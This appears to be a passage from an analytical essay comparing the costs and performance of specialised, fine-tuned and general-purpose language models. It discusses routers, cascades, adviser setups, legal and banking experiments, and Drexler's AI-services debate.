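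The technology writer Daniel Miessler (2026) argues in *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones* that work such as labelling emails or looking for intruders on a network isn't narrow, because people do it better if they have broad experience, and so do models. He expects general models to keep getting cheaper, and companies to use families of them in several sizes and supply the details of each task in the prompt.

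Miessler presents this as an intuition and gives no measurements. Bridgewater's results count against it, because the firm's fine-tuned model beat the best frontier model even after experts had written careful prompts. His price forecast looks better supported. According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents*, a list of announcements and articles, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 is meant for jobs such as classification and costs about 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5. OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price.

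List prices can be misleading. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Anthropic cancelled a planned price rise for its mid-range Claude Sonnet 5, so the model still costs a fifth as much per token as Claude Fable 5.1. But Anthropic's newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than older ones, so a customer can pay more for the same text even if the price per token hasn't changed.

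In *When will language models be good enough?*, AI researcher Colin Raffel (2026) suggests why small models might be enough even if large ones keep improving. Raffel compares language models with airliners, which stopped getting faster because halving the length of a flight wasn't worth the cost. Raffel also retells Simon Willison's story of asking Claude Fable to fix a simple visual fault in a program. The model built a system for running the program and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. A weaker model with suitable tools might have done the job better.

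If Raffel is right, small general models benefit as much as specialised ones. Once a cheap general model is good enough, a specialised model can save very little, because even if it cost nothing to run, it would save only the general model's price. Its break-even volume is therefore at least F / c_g. At GPT-5.6 Luna's price of 0.04 cents per exam question, recovering $500,000 would take at least 1.25 billion questions.

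### Devices, delay and privacy

A company may want a small model for reasons other than price per task. A model on a phone works without a connection, and the developer pays nothing for inference because the phone's owner supplies the chip and electricity. It also avoids the delay of sending a request to a data centre, which matters for live speech or suggestions that appear as someone types. Hospitals and banks may prefer a model on their own machines because their records stay on site.

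These are all reasons to run a model locally, but that model could still be a general one. Raffel mentions many reports that recent open-weight models can run on modest home computers and, as coding agents, are almost as useful as the closed frontier models of late 2025. Specialising becomes worthwhile when the device has too little memory to run a general model that does the job well enough.

### What buyers pay for

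There are few direct figures on how much companies spend on flagship, small and fine-tuned models, so most of the evidence is indirect. The best new source is Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. AllMind reports that Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, surveyed 495 US business decision-makers in November 2025 and estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models.

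Buyers seem to move to new general models quickly. Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A company that expects to recover the cost of a specialised model in a year should therefore assume that its competitors will switch to a newer general model at least once in that time.

华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese-language article about Anthropic's prospectus, reports that usage-based charges made up $13.1 billion of the company's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September. These customers spend enough for a cheaper model to be worth considering.

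Ordinary office work offers less to save. Users of Claude's business plan who don't use its programming agent, Claude Code, cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. A company with 1,000 such employees spends under $900,000 a year, so a $500,000 specialised model would have to replace more than half of that spending to pay for itself in a year. Programming is a more promising place to look for savings, because the heaviest 5% of Claude Code users on the same plan spend about 20 times as much per person. Cursor's decision to train its own programming model makes sense on these figures.

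These numbers don't separate Anthropic's flagship models from its small ones, and they don't cover what companies spend on open-weight models elsewhere. Shares of spending also understate how much work cheap models do. If a company gave half its tasks to a flagship model and half to a specialised one that cost a tenth as much per task, the specialised model would account for only 9% of the spending.

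## Can several specialised models together replace one general model?

A company could combine several specialised models, such as one that sorts emails, one that reads contracts and one that checks the results, and compare the whole system with a frontier model. Systems of several models have matched frontier models at a much lower price on some legal and banking tasks. However, the models in the best-documented system were all general-purpose, and the strongest of them helped with the hard parts.

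### Drexler's AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the fullest case for a system of specialists. Drexler was responding to AI safety researchers who expected superintelligence to be a single self-improving agent. He proposed that AI would instead grow as a collection of services, each doing a limited task such as translating a document or designing a part, and that with enough services the collection could do anything a general agent could.

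There will always be tasks that no existing service covers, but developing a new service is also a task. It involves interpreting the request, suggesting a design, building and testing the service, monitoring its performance and upgrading it. AI can take over these jobs one at a time, so the collection of services can keep growing without any single system that does everything. Some services handle only coordination, choosing and combining other services.

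Drexler saw practical advantages in keeping development separate from use. A translation service doesn't need to include the tools for building AI systems, and its developers can test a stable product thoroughly before releasing it.

A service with a narrow task may need broad knowledge. Drexler gives the example of translation, which improves with knowledge of history, psychology and engineering. His account also doesn't specify how developers build each service, so one general-purpose model could supply hundreds of them. He argues against a single all-purpose agent, and his argument supports specialised models less than it first seems to.

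Claude Fable 5's work on hurricanes fits this picture quite well, except that the developer of the new service was a general-purpose model.

### Would one jointly trained system do better?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that many complex tasks don't split neatly into parts. While writing the post, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and kept revising it, so it is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Ngo accepted that an AI system might have separate parts, but he expected better results from letting training decide what each part does than from giving each one a job that people can describe.

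Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a related argument about training a whole system together, so that each part adapts to the others. For example, a translation system could transcribe speech and then translate the text, but the text loses the speaker's tone of voice. A jointly trained system can learn to keep it. Shah expected collections of services to come first because they need less data and computing power. He then expected single systems to overtake them on one task after another.

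Drexler replied that most skills need few direct links to other skills. A system that plans chemical reactions rarely needs anything from one that reads ancient Greek. If two services work together constantly, developers can train them jointly and let them exchange internal numbers instead of text. That answers part of the objection, but Shah pointed out that such closely connected services would be harder to inspect, which removes one of the main attractions of Drexler's design.

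Evidence from programming agents gives each side some support. In *Subtask-Specific Routing*, Khalil notes that an agent spends most of its turns reading files, searching them and running tests. Khalil works on LiteLLM, software for using models from many companies. Its experimental router picks a model for each phase of the work. On part of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the router matched Claude Opus 5 at 46% lower cost. So programming divides into parts to some extent. But OpenAI folded its separate programming model into its general one, as Shah's argument would predict.

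Ngo's objection about shared abilities has held up better. People use the same faculties for most tasks, so if many services need to read, plan and reason, putting those abilities in one system may be more efficient. That system could also take on new tasks without retraining. General-purpose models now routinely do so from written instructions, and developers such as DeepSeek merge their specialised models back into one.

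Ngo also argued that combining services for an unfamiliar job requires broad understanding of the world, so the coordinator could become the kind of general agent that Drexler thought unnecessary. NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems* suggests that the coordinator can at least be small. Its Orchestrator-8B, trained with 552 synthetic problems, calls larger models and other tools as needed. The training rewards correct answers, low cost and speed. NVIDIA reports that Orchestrator-8B beat GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on three difficult benchmarks and cost less to run. This only partly answers Ngo, since the coordinator started as the general-purpose Qwen3-8B and could pass hard questions to larger models. The models it beat also date from 2025.

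Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, asked why someone couldn't build a general agent by connecting a planning service to one that carries out the plans. Many agents in 2026 are built much like this, though the same general-purpose model often does both jobs.

### Routers, cascades and advisers

A router chooses a model before any model has attempted the request. It may be a small classifier trained on past requests, or a list of rules such as "send refunds to the small model and legal threats to the large one". (The router inside a mixture of experts chooses between parts of a single model.)

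Choosing a model also costs money. Tangedipalli and Singh (2026), in *How many of your agent's calls actually need a frontier model?*, give a simple test of whether it is worth it:

share of calls the small model must take = cost of choosing / (large model's price − small model's price)

If a router costs 0.2 cents a call, the large model 1 cent and the small model 0.1 cents, routing breaks even when 22% of calls go to the small model. If the small model costs 0.85 cents instead, the break-even share is 133%, so routing can't save money.

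In their own test, only 7% of an agent's calls needed the frontier model. Routing the rest to a cheaper model cut the bill by 74% and lowered accuracy by about six points. For every $100 the agent used to cost, it now cost $26, and about $18 of that (68%) went to the frontier model. Replacing the cheaper model with a specialised one that cost nothing to run would therefore save only another $8. The specialised model would be more useful if it recovered some of the lost accuracy.

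A cascade lets the cheap model try first. Software or another model then checks the result and passes failures to a stronger model:

average cost = cheap attempt + check + (share passed on × strong attempt)

If a cheap model's attempt and the check on it cost 1 cent each, a strong model's attempt costs 10 cents, and the check sends 30% of requests to the strong model, the average cost is 5 cents per request. Each request sent to the strong model costs 12 cents, because the buyer pays for both attempts and the check.

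Braintrust (2026), a company that sells software for evaluating AI systems, compared six policies for handling support tickets. A cheap model alone resolved 68–70%. Two cascades resolved about 93% and cost less per ticket than always using the frontier model. A router based on written rules matched the frontier model's quality but cost more, so a poor method of choosing between models can eliminate the saving.

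A cascade works only as well as its check on the cheaper model's work, and that work is difficult to check when agents act on real records. Guy (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 business workflows in areas such as retail and car insurance. Many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records. Checking only the agent's final message would miss many of these failures. The stronger model may also have to undo the cheaper model's actions, such as a refund to the wrong customer.

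A cheaper model can need help more often than its average score suggests. In Guy's test, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and the open-weight Kimi K3 in 57.4%. When a task counted only if all 20 attempts succeeded, Claude scored 47.5% and Kimi 17.6%, so the gap grew from about 9 points to about 30.

With an adviser, the cheap model does the whole job, but queries a stronger model when it is unsure and uses the advice to continue. Nobody has to divide the job in advance, so this design avoids much of Ngo's objection about tasks that can't be split. It is also simple to set up. An example in the documentation for Agno, a software toolkit for building agents, gives GPT-5 mini two advisers, with instructions to send difficult code to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and planning questions to GPT-5.5.

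### The legal and banking experiments

Fireworks AI and Harvey tested a setup in which the open-weight GLM 5.1 did the work and could consult Claude Opus 4.7 as an adviser. They used the same 100 legal tasks as for the fine-tuned Kimi K2.6.

| System | Tasks passed | Inference cost | Cost per task passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 alone | 12 | $121 | $10 |
| GLM 5.1 consulting Claude | 18 | $368 | $20 |
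| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 | $68 |

GLM controlled when to request advice and made 0.83 requests per task on average. It usually made them while checking its work and sometimes halfway through a draft. After receiving advice, it took more turns than when working alone, so some of the improvement came from extra work by the cheap model.

The cost saving is much more certain than the gain in quality. ZenML's *Hybrid Agent Architecture with Open-Source Workers and Frontier Advisors for Legal AI* (2026) gives a standard error of about 2.5 tasks when the same system repeats the test. The standard error of the difference between two systems is then about 3.5 tasks, so a four-task lead over Claude could easily be due to chance. ZenML also notes that the method depends on the worker recognising when it needs help, which a smaller model might not manage.

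GLM's 83 requests to Claude added about $247, or roughly $3 each, including GLM's extra work. If every request cost the same, GLM could consult Claude about 2.8 times per task before the combination cost as much as Claude alone.

The fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 passed 15 of the same tasks for $84 without an adviser, so specialising one model was cheaper than combining two general ones. A fine-tuned worker with a frontier adviser might do better than either approach. Fireworks AI says it wants to study whether small specialised models could take over some of the adviser's work, which would test a system of specialists much more directly.

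Nambiar (2026) describes the newer banking experiment in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*. He observed that the same prompt can leave different models prone to different mistakes, so he adapted the instructions to each model. In one set-up, he also sent difficult situations to a larger model. He measured success at three levels of spending on tasks held back for testing.

The 7% figure leaves out developers' time, a fixed cost that matters most to a bank with a small inference bill. The method also requires some way to tell successful runs from failed ones. This is fairly easy when the task is transferring money to the right account, but much harder when it is giving a customer good advice.

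Neither experiment replaced general-purpose models with specialists. GLM and Claude are both general-purpose. Nambiar specialised the instructions and, in the set-up with routing, relied on a larger model for difficult situations. *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (Abitbol, 2026) describes a similar choice at the financial company Revolut, which uses the open-weight GLM 5.3 by default for roughly 2,000 engineers and keeps frontier services for exceptions.

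### The cost of coordination

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy studied the same trade-off among people in their 1992 paper "The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge". Adam Smith had argued that the size of the market limits how far people specialise. Becker and Murphy thought the cost of coordinating specialists was often the tighter limit. A large city has many paediatricians with nearly the same skills, who could divide the work further if the number of patients were the only constraint. In a simplified form of their model, output per worker depends on the number of specialists, n:

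output per worker = benefit of specialising(n) − cost of coordinating(n)

Adding specialists is worthwhile until one more would add as much burden as benefit. People specialise more as knowledge grows because it increases the benefit of adding specialists.

AI models exchange messages quickly and cheaply, so they can coordinate more easily than people. But they may also benefit less from specialising. A person who spends ten years training as a surgeon can't spend those years training as a lawyer, whereas a developer can train one model in both fields and then run thousands of copies.

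Errors also add up when a job passes through many hands. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a general-purpose model gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the job correctly in 82% of cases:

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

Specialised models that made half as many errors would raise this to 90%. Now suppose the job passes between models ten times, and each handover loses something important 2% of the time:

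0.995^20 × 0.98^10 ≈ 0.74

The specialists do better than the general model only if about 99% or more of the handovers succeed.

Errors aren't independent in practice, which can favour handovers between models. Vin Vashishta describes research in which models were given a full plan and all the knowledge they needed, yet their accuracy per step fell as their own mistakes built up in their context. A single model that works through all 20 steps may therefore do worse than 82%. If a check removes mistakes before each handover, the next model can start without them.

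### Simple tasks that need broad judgement

Miessler's objection that small tasks often draw on broad experience is especially serious for a system with a router. Suppose an invoice arrives from a regular supplier with a new bank account number. An experienced accountant would suspect fraud and phone the supplier. Because the invoice looks routine, the router sends it to a specialised document reader, which copies the number correctly. A check on the copying finds no errors, so the system never calls the model that might have detected the problem.

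Specialised models can learn some of this judgement from examples, as Bridgewater's did when it learned which news its investors cared about. A company can also measure how often broad judgement matters by also sending a random 1% of routine cases to a frontier model and having a person review the disagreements. For the hypothetical insurer with 100,000 emails a month, this would add about $5 to the monthly inference bill. Common problems would show up in the sample quickly, but a kind of fraud that occurs in one email in 10,000 would appear only about once every ten months.
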